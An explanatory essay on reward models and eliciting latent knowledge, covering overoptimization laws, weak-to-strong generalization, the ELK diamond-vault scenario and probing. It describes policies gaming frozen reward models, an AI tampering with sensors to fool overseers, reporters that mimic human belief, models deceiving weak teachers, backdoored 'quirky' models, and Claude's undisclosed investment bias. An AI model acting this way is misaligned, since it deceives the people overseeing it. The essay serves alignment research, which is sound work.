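Suppose clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1. The formula then gives a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. The Bradley–Terry loss penalises the reward model by −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability it gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. Training adjusts the weights to lower the total loss over all comparisons. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change it.

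The policy then learns by reinforcement learning, with the scores as its reward. For language models, developers usually also penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, so training maximises

average score − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In Christiano and colleagues' main experiments, the policy kept acting while people compared clips of its recent behavior and the reward model learned from all the comparisons so far. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip.

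### Whose concepts

Suppose the crew of a fishing boat compare videos of hauls, and their choices train a reward model that is then used to train the boat's steering policy. The crew can only reward distinctions they notice. The reward model can only learn their choices in terms of distinctions it can represent, and the policy can only act on the distinctions it has.

A reward model for text usually starts as a pretrained language model with one extra output for the score. It can form new concepts while it learns from comparisons, but comparisons carry very little information, only a few hundred bits per hour from each person according to *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). So the reward model will probably base its scores mostly on concepts it already has. If it has no concept of fish, it can make the same mistake about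 flounders as a policy that also lacks that concept.

Theories of reward learning often assume that this problem doesn't arise. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) works out when a learner can reliably pick a good answer from several candidates, given examples of which answers are acceptable. It assumes that the true reward is one of the functions the learner chooses among. If all of those functions treat whales as fish, and the crew don't, the assumption is false, and collecting more comparisons won't change that.

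A reward model's concepts can also be good enough for the old policy but not for one that has formed new concepts. If the policy learns to tell whales from fish and the reward model doesn't, the reward model will give a haul of whale the same score as an equally heavy haul of tuna. If whales are easier to catch, the policy will learn to catch whales. Finally, the crew may not know about the sound that stops fish from spawning. If the sound also drives fish into the net, the crew will prefer the videos in which the policy used it.

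### Frozen reward models

Researchers noticed early on that a fixed reward model goes wrong as the policy changes. To test whether fresh comparisons mattered, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents using only comparisons from the beginning of training. These agents did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. An untrained Pong player mostly loses points, so the early clips presumably gave the reward model many examples of losing a point and few of winning one.

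For nine Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues took the best reward model from a successful run, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent didn't play significantly better in any game than agents that learned alongside a half-trained reward model, though starting with a trained one should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. It found behaviour that the reward model overrated, so its predicted reward kept rising while its real score collapsed. When Ibarz and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during training, such episodes were temporary.

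So a reward model that works well for one agent can be badly wrong about another. But the experiments don't show that the new agents had formed new concepts. An agent can find a loophole by chance, by doing something ordinary in an unusual place, which is the familiar problem of distribution shift. Ibarz and colleagues also tested the fix under unusually good conditions. In most of their runs, the "rater" was a program that read the game's true score, so it could judge any clip correctly, however strange the agent's behaviour became.

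### How far a policy can push a fixed reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same effect in language models. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements, and then trained policies against the smaller models. This let them calculate the "true" score, meaning the large model's, at every stage.

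Under reinforcement learning, the true score followed a simple law:

true score = *d* (α − β ln *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, so it measures how far the policy has moved. The constant α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly the reward model becomes misleading. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, the law gives these values:

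| Distance *d* | KL divergence | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.0 |
| 35 | 1,225 | −2.3 |

The score peaks where its slope, α − β − β ln *d*, is zero, which is at ln *d* = α/β − 1 = 2.33, or *d* ≈ 10.3. The score falls back to zero at ln *d* = α/β = 3.33, or *d* ≈ 28. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than it was before training. The smaller reward model's own score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score will see steady progress.

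Larger reward models had a smaller β. In this example, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.2 moves the peak from 10.3 to about 55.

In the law, α and β are fixed for a whole training run, and no term represents a policy that acquires, partway through training, a distinction the reward model lacks. If the new distinction exposes a loophole, the true score could fall suddenly while *d* hardly changes. The learner that began harpooning whales after it split its concept of fish had an average KL divergence of only 0.00045, or a *d* of about 0.02. Gao and colleagues warn that a small, well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget. They also expect that the law may break down for models capable enough to manipulate the reward model on purpose.

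One of their results is somewhat reassuring. They trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a reward model with only 12 million. Presumably both policies had many concepts that the reward model lacked, and the larger one had more. Yet the true score peaked at almost the same distance for both, so a policy doesn't necessarily exploit every distinction that its reward model misses. But these policies had most of their concepts from the start, and two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend.

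Because the large reward model defined the true score, the experiment also couldn't test what happens when raters are wrong about what they want. Gao and colleagues call this the experiment's main limitation.

### More comparisons of the same kind

Collecting more comparisons before training helps, but the gains shrink quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit on how much a policy can gain from *M* comparisons:

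gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here σ is how much the true scores of answers vary, *K* is the KL divergence that developers allow, and *p* is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is 1 and *K* is large enough not to matter, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow at most 5.4σ.

In their model, *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* different answers, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of them. The expected maximum of many random draws grows very slowly with the number of draws. The formula also suggests that developers should increase the allowed KL divergence only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

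Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best score, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well.

Their proof leaves out concepts. It assumes that a comparison between two answers gives no information about an answer that nobody compared, whereas a real reward model that has learned to give low scores to answers about injured cod will probably give low scores to answers about injured trout too. Generalising this way makes reward models useful, but it also creates the danger. Uncompared answers are average on the whole in the proof, but a real reward model may give one a very high score for the wrong reason, and training will push the policy towards answers like that.

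### A weak teacher and a strong student

If a reward model already has the right concept, the raters' labels may only need to indicate which concept to use. The reward model could then end up with better judgement than the raters. This is the hope behind *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than they are.

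Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the strong student recovers. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 64% has recovered a fifth of the gap.

The method depends on the student already representing the task. If a weak teacher mislabels whales at random, a student with a clear concept of fish may learn that concept more easily than it memorises the mistakes. But if the teacher consistently labels whales as fish, the student can learn the teacher's concept instead.

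In its baseline experiments, *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) found that students often recovered more than half of the gap on ordinary language tasks but rarely more than 20% on reward modelling. One explanation for the weaker result is that "the answer people would prefer" isn't a single clear concept in the student's network. Burns and colleagues got better results by first training the student to produce the kind of answers it would later judge, which they suggest makes the task more salient to the student. The gain remained when they gave the same extra training to the model that learned from correct labels, so it didn't come only from better general performance.

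They also point out that pretraining data may make these experiments too easy. People have written a great deal about what makes an answer good, so the student may have learned the concept from human text. A model that forms its own concept during reinforcement learning won't have learned it that way, and its supervisors may have no words for it.

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove that a small two-layer reward model can learn a task efficiently from a weak teacher while keeping its other abilities. They confirmed the result on synthetic data. The result depends on pretraining, which has already organised the student's activity around a set of tasks, so the student only has to find the right direction in that activity. This supports the idea that weak labels can bring out a concept, but it doesn't address how a student would form one that pretraining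 left out.

Outside reward modelling, weak supervision can work very well. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) trained strong models on a weaker model's attempts at interactive tasks, such as finding products in a simulated online shop. In the shop, a version that searched for the best combination of steps from different attempts earned 11.6% more reward than a strong model with standard supervised training. But it is much easier to define success at shopping than to define a good answer.

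It is also unclear how well a weakly supervised reward model performs when preferences change. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines this and, as its title suggests, warns against relying on gains measured on the original kind of data. A policy with new concepts is likely to produce outputs for which the original data are a poor guide.

### Fresh comparisons during training

The most direct remedy is to keep asking people about the policy's latest behaviour. Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate how much this would help. If developers train a new reward model at each of *k* evenly spaced points, the law becomes

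true score = *d* (α − β ln *d* + β ln *k*)

In the earlier example, the true score with one frozen reward model peaks at 3.1, at a distance of 10.3. Four rounds of that length, each with a new reward model, raise it to 12.4 at a distance of 41. With one frozen reward model, the score at that distance would be about −4.8.

This result comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Each new reward model therefore has to be as good a guide to the new policy as the first one was to the old. That assumption seems reasonable while raters and reward models can follow what the policy is doing, but less so if the policy is forming concepts that they lack.

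Fresh comparisons work best in the flounder case. Once the policy starts crushing flounders, the crew see it in the videos and object. If the reward model has formed a concept of fish by then, the new comparisons can attach the penalty to it. They can also help when the concept of whales splits from that of fish, because the crew can see hauls of whale and judge them.

The reward model may still learn little about rare cases. Ibarz and colleagues' largest experiments used 6,800 comparisons, or 13,600 randomly chosen clips. If whales appear in one clip in 10,000, the crew have about a one-in-four chance of never seeing one. Even if they do see one, a single comparison among thousands probably won't teach the reward model much.

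Under Aouad and colleagues' law, developers have little left to gain from stale comparisons, which makes fresh ones look more attractive. But the law assumes that developers choose pairs to compare without knowing anything about their true scores. Aouad and colleagues list extending the theory to comparisons chosen during training among their directions for future work.

### A reward model with the policy's concepts

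Developers could also rebuild the reward model from the latest version of the policy, so that it starts with the concepts the policy has formed. If the policy has learned to tell whales from fish, the new reward model probably can too, and a few comparisons might be enough to teach it which of the two the crew want to protect. A more radical version of the same idea is a reward function that takes the policy's internal activity directly as input.

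There is little evidence that this would help. Ibarz and colleagues let the reward model and the policy share weights in Atari games and found no significant improvement. Their rewards were mostly simple functions of the game's score, so perhaps the reward model didn't need the policy's concepts.

Some methods train the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, and use the policy's own probabilities as the scores. In effect, the reward model and the policy have the same concepts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimize as well, so sharing concepts doesn't stop a policy from moving beyond what the comparisons can support. The paper also found that Gao and colleagues' law describes this over-optimization accurately, and that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features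 such as the length of an answer.

Giving a reward model new concepts would probably achieve little without new comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that training on the same comparisons four times didn't change the true score, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A rebuilt reward model might represent whales separately, but the old comparisons don't show what the crew thinks of them.

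### Written rules that people can amend

Developers can write the standard down and have a model score outputs against it, instead of inferring the standard from comparisons. Anthropic, for example, has trained its Claude models using a written constitution. If the policy's concept of fish splits, the crew can add "this includes whales" to the rule and have the model score everything again, which takes much less work than collecting thousands of new comparisons. Written rules are therefore the best remedy in the whale case once someone has noticed that a decision is needed.

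The meaning of a written rule depends on the concepts of the model that reads it. If that model's concept of "fish" changes, the rule's meaning changes even if nobody edits it. A model that can't tell a flounder from the seabed won't protect flounders just because the rule mentions them.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose a way to test whether a list of rules covers enough. They replace the single score with many separate requirements, each with its own test situations and passing mark. A self-driving car, for example, might have one requirement for ordinary roads and another for rare hazards. Once the car passes on ordinary roads, driving better there adds nothing to its evaluation and can't make up for hitting a pedestrian. Separate requirements would also keep a whale that appears in one situation out of 10,000 from being lost in an average,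 provided that somebody has written a requirement about whales.

Developers would keep some requirements out of training and check whether the system meets those too. If it does, it has probably learned something more general than the rules it trained on. Suppose developers want to estimate how much worse the system does on new requirements, to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. Using the simplest method in the paper, they would need to write about 3,500 new requirements, with ten examples for each. These requirements also have to be a fair sample of everything the developers care about. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing requirements that capture people's intentions remains an open problem, and developers can't sample requirements about things they have never thought of.

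### Asking when the reward model is unsure

Random sampling spends most of the raters' time on clips that the reward model already scores accurately. To focus on clips where the reward model was uncertain, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This made the results worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that the method was slower than choosing clips at random and no better, so they went back to random sampling.

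New concepts are particularly hard for this method. If three reward models all treat whales as fish, they will agree about a haul of whale, so there will be no disagreement to prompt a question. They are more likely to disagree about blurry videos. Armstrong's group deliberately trained its candidate goals to disagree, which is more promising, but at least one candidate still has to learn the new distinction.

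The policy, or another strong model, may be better placed to notice that a question has come up. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model identifies when it needs a weak teacher's label. This improved results in all the paper's experiments, but the weak and strong models differed only in size. The paper cautions that strong models sometimes deceive weak teachers, so the classifier that decides whether the model knows the answer may not be reliable in future systems.

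In the whale case, a system like this could ask the crew whether the old rule covers whales as soon as it starts to treat them as a separate category. But it would have to detect that the crew's answer might matter, and a model that is correctly confident that whales aren't fish might not.

### What the raters don't know

None of this helps much if the crew don't know that the sound stops fish from spawning. They compare two videos and prefer the one with the fuller net. New comparisons repeat this mistake, and a reward model with better concepts learns to predict it more accurately. The crew haven't written a rule about the sound because they don't know they need one. They also agree with one another, so their comparisons don't make the reward model uncertain.

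AI assistance for the raters is a partial exception. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed training a series of agents in which each one helps people to evaluate the next. To judge a novel, for example, a person might use an assistant that summarises the plot and checks how the characters develop. Each of those jobs is easier than writing the novel, so people can train the assistant first. (Two models could also argue about the novel in front of the rater, as in debate.)

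On the boat, an assistant might report that egg counts have fallen in every bay where the policy used the sound. The crew can understand that without a new concept and check it by counting eggs. Assistance can therefore make up for missing knowledge when the harm has consequences that raters already understand and care about. It can also help with flounders and whales by pointing out cases that a tired rater would miss.

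Somebody has to think of each thing an evaluation should measure. Leike and colleagues warn that if an evaluation leaves out one aspect of the result, the agent may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggest having another agent look for omissions. That agent would need a concept that covers the problem, and it could miss the same things as the raters if it learned what matters from their judgements. Leike and colleagues also leave open whether an early assistant's mistakes would grow as each agent helps to train the next.

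Raters could try to learn the policy's new concept themselves, as chess grandmasters did by studying puzzles based on AlphaZero's concepts. But researchers first had to find those concepts in AlphaZero's network. Someone would have to do the same for the policy, since possibly no human has formed the concept yet.

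## Eliciting latent knowledge from a model whose concepts differ from ours

Raters would need much less help if a model reported what it had learned. A fishing policy that can predict next year's catch presumably has some information about how the sound affects spawning, even if the crew would never think to look for it. Getting a model to report such information honestly is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano, Cotra and Xu set it out in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

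### A diamond and a camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and mechanical devices. Its predictor takes recent video from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People can't follow most of the action sequences, but they can watch the predicted videos and say which ones look good. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video people would approve of.

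That search might find actions that swap the diamond for a fake, or that make the camera show a diamond whatever happens in the room, and the predicted video would look perfect. More cameras would help, but a capable enough system may find plans that fool all of them. Christiano and colleagues also don't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

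The predictor must have the missing information in some form, because it has to account for the tampering to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is "no", people reject the plan, even if they don't understand how the tampering works.

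The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault and people can tell what happened. Developers would then hope the reporter keeps answering honestly when a stronger AI takes over.

### Two reporters with the same training score

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which variables depend on which and probabilities describing those dependencies. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever is there.

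One possible reporter, the direct translator, infers the person's variables from the predictor's. It finds the points occupied by diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? |
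|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it after clumsily covering the camera | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | No | Yes |

Only the last case separates the two reporters, and people can't label it correctly. If such a case gets into the training data, people will label it "yes", which favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues think developers can reduce this problem, for example by penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, and by training an AI critic to point out what people may have missed. But even with perfect labels, the honest reporter and the simulator get the same score.

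### When the predictor has no concept of a diamond

Translation would be easy if the predictor had a single variable for the diamond. Matching up two nets with different concepts is harder, and Christiano and colleagues call this problem ontology identification. The predictor might work at a lower level than people do, representing atoms instead of solid objects. It might also work at a higher level, predicting what a society does from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches that fit neither description and may have no short translation.

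Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. For example, people who blame the flu on miasma, or bad air, might question an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill with the flu after a party, the AI should ideally say that miasma was present, because people use the word for a pattern that has a real cause. If someone poisoned the guests, it should say that miasma wasn't the cause. But they wouldn't reject a training method over the AI's answer about miasma, since the concept is too vague for that answer to be clearly wrong.

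A solution to this narrow problem would have to answer questions like "Will there be fewer fish in the bay next year?", but it wouldn't have to explain to the crew how the sound works or decide whether a rule about fish covers whales. Christiano and colleagues think people might be able to stay safe using such answers alone, and leave the difficult questions to their wiser future selves. They accept that this wouldn't catch every kind of manipulation. For example, an advert might change what someone values five years later without anything looking wrong along the way. They tentatively suggest comparing many possible futures, since most of the adverts the person could have seen wouldn't have had that effect.

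They also mostly consider a predictor that has finished training, whereas de Blanc considered an agent whose ontology changes as it learns. They see this as largely a difference of framing and think his method of matching two models is vulnerable to similar counterexamples.

### Teaching people the predictor's concepts

Christiano and colleagues test ideas by playing a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a conceivable case where it fails. If the breaker finds one clear failure, however unlikely, the builder has to revise the method. Christiano and colleagues set this strict standard because they don't want to depend on a method that works for human-level AI but fails soon after AI passes that level.

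The builder could have one person operate the vault, try to fool a second person, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator exploits one, while the observer thinks to check only three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer would get the answer wrong in training, but one that simulates a person patient enough to check all hundred would get it right. That reporter would still fail to detect a trick based on physics that nobody knows.

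People could try to learn the physics by doing science with AI assistants. Christiano and colleagues grant that the assistants are honest and work as well as possible, but object that gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights, may acquire some kinds of knowledge much more efficiently than science does. For comparison, they point to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train than a more powerful AlphaFold that only made predictions.

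*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls for a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone. Within that limit, people might still understand much less than the predictor does. A reporter that simulated the best-informed person would then pass every test but fail to detect some tricks.

This shows that AI-assisted science could fail, but not that it probably would. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts seem to have learned something from four examples of each, whereas mathematicians had learned very little from the Navier–Stokes proof after two weeks. People may also need only the part of the predictor's knowledge that affects the diamond. Explaining one suspicious plan is a much smaller job for an assistant than teaching a whole science, but it is hard to know which plans are suspicious.

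The builder's next idea, imitative generalization, replaces the science with a direct search for the change to people's Bayes net that would most improve their predictions. People then reason with the new net. But the net that predicts best may have no variables for diamonds or robbers, so people who adopted it could predict the video very well and still not know how to answer the question.

Christiano and colleagues don't think this makes the problem hopeless. They compare the problem to being given the code for a simulation of our universe. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the code, but only a few years to work out which parts of it correspond to everyday objects, because the right match could be obvious once someone found it. But there is no account of how people would recognise the right match for any net they might receive.

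### Penalising the wrong reporter

Since labels can't distinguish the two reporters, training could penalise something only the simulator does. The simulator has to model how people reason, which seems more complicated than translating between two sets of concepts, so a penalty for complexity might favour the translator.

But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts differ more from people's. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. They imagine inhabitants who see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid and think in terms of objects that move diagonally or flicker. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, while a simulator only needs the rules for how the objects behave. If the objects are made of enough cells, the translator is more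 complicated than the simulator.

A penalty for computing time looks somewhat better, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. The penalty fails if simulating a person is easy enough, because the time needed for that simulation stays the same while the time the translator needs grows with the predictor.

One of the more promising ideas is to look for odd patterns across many answers. Suppose the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a thief. A harmless-looking pattern of memory access, X, leads to tampering with the camera 49% of the time. The predictor knows this, but people think the chance is 1%. When X occurs, the diamond therefore looks safe about half the time.

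The translator reports tampering in 49% of these cases and a safe diamond in 1%, and the two reports are unrelated. The simulator has to account for how often the diamond looks safe, and a person would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations. It therefore reports tampering and a safe diamond in about 25% of cases each, but almost never together. Unrelated reports at those rates would coincide in about 6% of cases. People could notice this pattern without knowing what X does or labelling any hard case correctly.

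A reporter trained against this check could learn to adjust its answers until the pattern disappeared. Christiano and colleagues suspect this would often be possible, though they say their argument is far from conclusive. In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case.

If they had to act without a solution, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering. This makes sense as long as nobody has trained the reporters to raise alarms or disagree for its own sake. False alarms could also add up. If 20 reporters each independently raised a false alarm on 1% of safe plans, people would reject about 18% of safe plans.

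### Training the reporter alongside the predictor

Developers could instead train the reporter and the predictor together from the start. Christiano and colleagues allow for this in their formal statement of the problem, where developers may either train the whole model on a modified loss or add the reporter afterwards. A simple version of the modified loss would be

total loss = prediction loss + *c* · question-answering loss

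where *c* sets how much the answers matter. The question-answering loss changes the layers that the two share, as well as the reporter itself. If the predictor started to lose its concept of a diamond, the answers would get worse, and training would push the network to keep the concept or make it readable again.

Starting early might also favour the translator. Early in training, the predictor may represent the diamond well before it has a good model of how people judge videos. If the translator forms first and the labels contain no mistakes, training creates no pressure to replace it. As the predictor's concepts change, training on easy questions could gradually correct the translation.

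In an appendix on shared weights, Christiano and colleagues discuss the main danger, which is that joint training can make the simulator easier to learn too. A predictor that has learned about a world with people in it already has a model of people, and they think a jointly trained reporter would almost inevitably reuse it. They don't focus on this danger because preventing the reuse wouldn't solve the problem, since the reporter could still learn its own model of people.

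Another danger is that the network keeps two concepts of a diamond. Joint training rewards it for answering easy questions, and a crude concept is enough for those. The network might keep the crude concept for the reporter and predict the video with a better one that the reporter never reads. Researchers could test for this by removing the representation that the reporter uses and checking whether the predicted videos get worse. If they don't, the reporter isn't reading the concept that the predictor relies on.

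Choosing *c* doesn't remove either danger. If *c* is too small, the predictor may drop the human concept anyway. If it is too large, the predictor may get worse at predicting, which Christiano and colleagues' problem statement rules out. Joint training looks like a reasonable way to keep a translation up to date, but developers would still need some other reason to expect the training to produce a translator.

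### Would a general solution prove too much?

*Implications of Automated Ontology Identification*, a response to ARC's report, argues that a general, automatic solution would have to do something implausible. The paper sets two requirements for a solution. The reporter must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes". It must also answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set, which consists of the cases that people can label themselves.

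These sound modest, but together they allow a kind of bootstrapping. If the reporter answers "yes" in a new case, the answer must be correct, so developers can add the case to the easy set and train another predictor and reporter on the larger set:

*E*₀ ⊂ *E*₁ ⊂ *E*₂ ⊂ …

If developers can always find a suitable predictor for the next round, nothing stops the process before it covers every case, including situations so strange that people would have to revise their concepts to describe them.

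People revise concepts partly according to their goals. The essay gives the example of a paragliding event whose organisers distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. When a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence, the organisers had to decide how to treat that pilot. To extend people's concepts to such cases, or to stop extending them at the right point, a reporter would need to know what people wanted the concepts for. But its training data contained only answers to factual questions, so it is unclear where it would have learned this.

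Several commenters objected that bootstrapping can't create information, because whatever the reporter infers must already follow from the first set of labels. The reply was that this is the essay's point, since the essay presents bootstrapping as an absurd consequence of the two requirements, not as a method to use.

Another objection is that the argument depends on perfect safety. If a reporter made one mistake in every 1,024 cases and developers added half a million cases, about 500 would be wrong, and later reporters would learn from them. The process therefore couldn't go on for long with a reporter that was reliable but imperfect. One proposed fix was to accept only cases on which several reporters agree, but a commenter pointed out that the reporters might all make the same mistakes.

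The process could also continue forever without making meaningful progress. For example, a classifier that handles essays of up to 100,000 characters could improve in every round by learning to ignore one more blank space at the end. It would keep solving new cases without learning anything about longer essays.

A more damaging reply is that "every case" could either include or exclude cases in which the question has no clear answer. If it excludes them, a reporter that covered every case would be impressive but wouldn't need to know anyone's values. If it includes them, there was never much reason to think a solution could meet the requirements. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" in unclear cases, and the system could choose plans that leave the diamond plainly safe. Christiano and colleagues had already set unclear cases aside, so this reply seems to answer most of the argument against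 their narrow version.

This is only a partial answer, because the reporter has to recognise which cases are unclear. In one example from the discussion, a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog seems healthy but starves, because its body can't use any food on Earth. The same change to a diamond would be harmless. A reporter that has learned to ignore changes in position and rotation would have to treat this change differently for dogs and diamonds, even if the people who labelled its training data had never heard of mirror-image molecules.

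The essay doesn't offer a formal proof of impossibility. According to the essay, even with such a proof, people could still identify concepts by studying a network piece by piece.

### Experiments with readers of internal activity

A probe is about the simplest reporter possible, and researchers can test it on models that give false answers to questions they can answer correctly. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned "quirky" language models to make systematic mistakes on subjects such as arithmetic and geography whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A probe for the truth and a probe for what the model was about to say would both look accurate on ordinary prompts, but they would disagree when the prompt contained "Bob".

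Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one. If a model's answers scored 0.9 in ordinary contexts and 0.4 in Bob's, the gap would be 0.5. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the two contexts, which would mean a score of about 0.85 in this example. When the test questions were also harder than the probe's training questions, it recovered 75%.

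This is good evidence that a model's activity can contain a correct answer that its output doesn't. But the models probably had the relevant concepts before they learned Bob's mistakes, and the probes targeted concepts that people also have. Probing would be harder if the model represented the answer in terms that people had never used.

Asking a model what it knows can fail even when it shares our concepts. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Owain Evans, director of the research group TruthfulAI, discussed an experiment in which Claude estimated the probability that the AI investment bubble would burst. Claude gave lower estimates to users who mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not to those who mentioned Google or OpenAI, and it didn't disclose the bias.

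Evans's group has also worked on activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary language. Unlike a probe, an oracle can answer many different questions. In principle, it could reveal a plan to deceive even when the model's behaviour looks harmless. Models may also have difficulty hiding from an oracle, because their current training gives them no feedback on how an oracle would describe their activity.

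Qureshi reports promising but mixed results. Activation oracles can recover hidden information, but they also make up explanations. Evans thinks the oracles may be able to detect that a malicious backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) is active. He is less optimistic that they could find an inactive one or work out its trigger.

Made-up explanations of an unfamiliar concept would be especially hard to catch because researchers would have nothing to check them against, as with the invented words. Training an oracle also brings back the problem of the two reporters, since a plausible guess about what the activity ought to mean could score as well as a translation of it.

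Researchers can find a direction in a network's activity that changes its behaviour without fully understanding the corresponding concept. Evans's work on persona vectors finds such directions by comparing a model's activity with and without a trait, such as flattery or evil. Researchers can then use the direction to strengthen or weaken the trait, but they can't learn from it everything the model associates with "evil".

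Good results on ordinary cases can also be misleading. In another of Evans's experiments, a model trained on normal recipes mixed with harmful seafood recipes seemed fine until a prompt mentioned the sea. It suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the same question was about the maritime industry. A reporter could similarly fail in a context that nobody thought to test.

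Chess would allow a better test of the two reporters. Researchers could train a reporter on AlphaZero's activity using beginners' judgements of who is winning, in simple positions where beginners are right. They could then test it in positions where beginners are usually wrong, using a deep search by a strong engine to determine who is winning. A translator would agree with the engine, while a simulator would repeat the beginners' mistakes. "Winning" is still a human concept, but AlphaZero's evaluation relies partly on concepts that people don't have.

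### How a probe ages

When further training moves a representation, as it did on the fishing boat, an old probe's accuracy depends on how far the representation moved. Suppose the average activity is 2 units to one side of the probe's threshold for fish and 2 units to the other side for everything else, with a standard deviation of 1 unit in every direction. If training rotates the concept by an angle θ and changes nothing else, the old probe's accuracy is Φ(2 cos θ), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*.

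| Rotation of the concept | Accuracy of the old probe | Accuracy after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 30° | 95.8% | 97.7% |
| 60° | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 90° | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 120° | 15.9% | 97.7% |

In this simplified case, a probe loses accuracy slowly at first and then quickly. This suggests that a probe fitted before the sharp early rotation that crosscoders show would soon be useless, and that one fitted after it should last longer. How long the later probe would last under heavy reinforcement learning is a separate question.

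A probe can also fail without any rotation. If training shifts all of the network's activity by 2 units towards the "fish" side, the non-fish examples are now centred on the threshold, and the probe labels half of them as fish. With equal numbers of fish and non-fish, accuracy drops to about 75%. Moving the threshold fixes this.

Developers can detect both problems by keeping a set of labelled examples and running them through each new version of the network. A set of 1,000 examples is large enough to show a drop from 97.7% to 95.8%. Refitting needs little computation, because running 5,000 examples of 100 tokens each through a network means processing half a million tokens, a tiny fraction of what pretraining uses. Labels cost more, but developers can reuse the old ones if the concept still has the same boundary.

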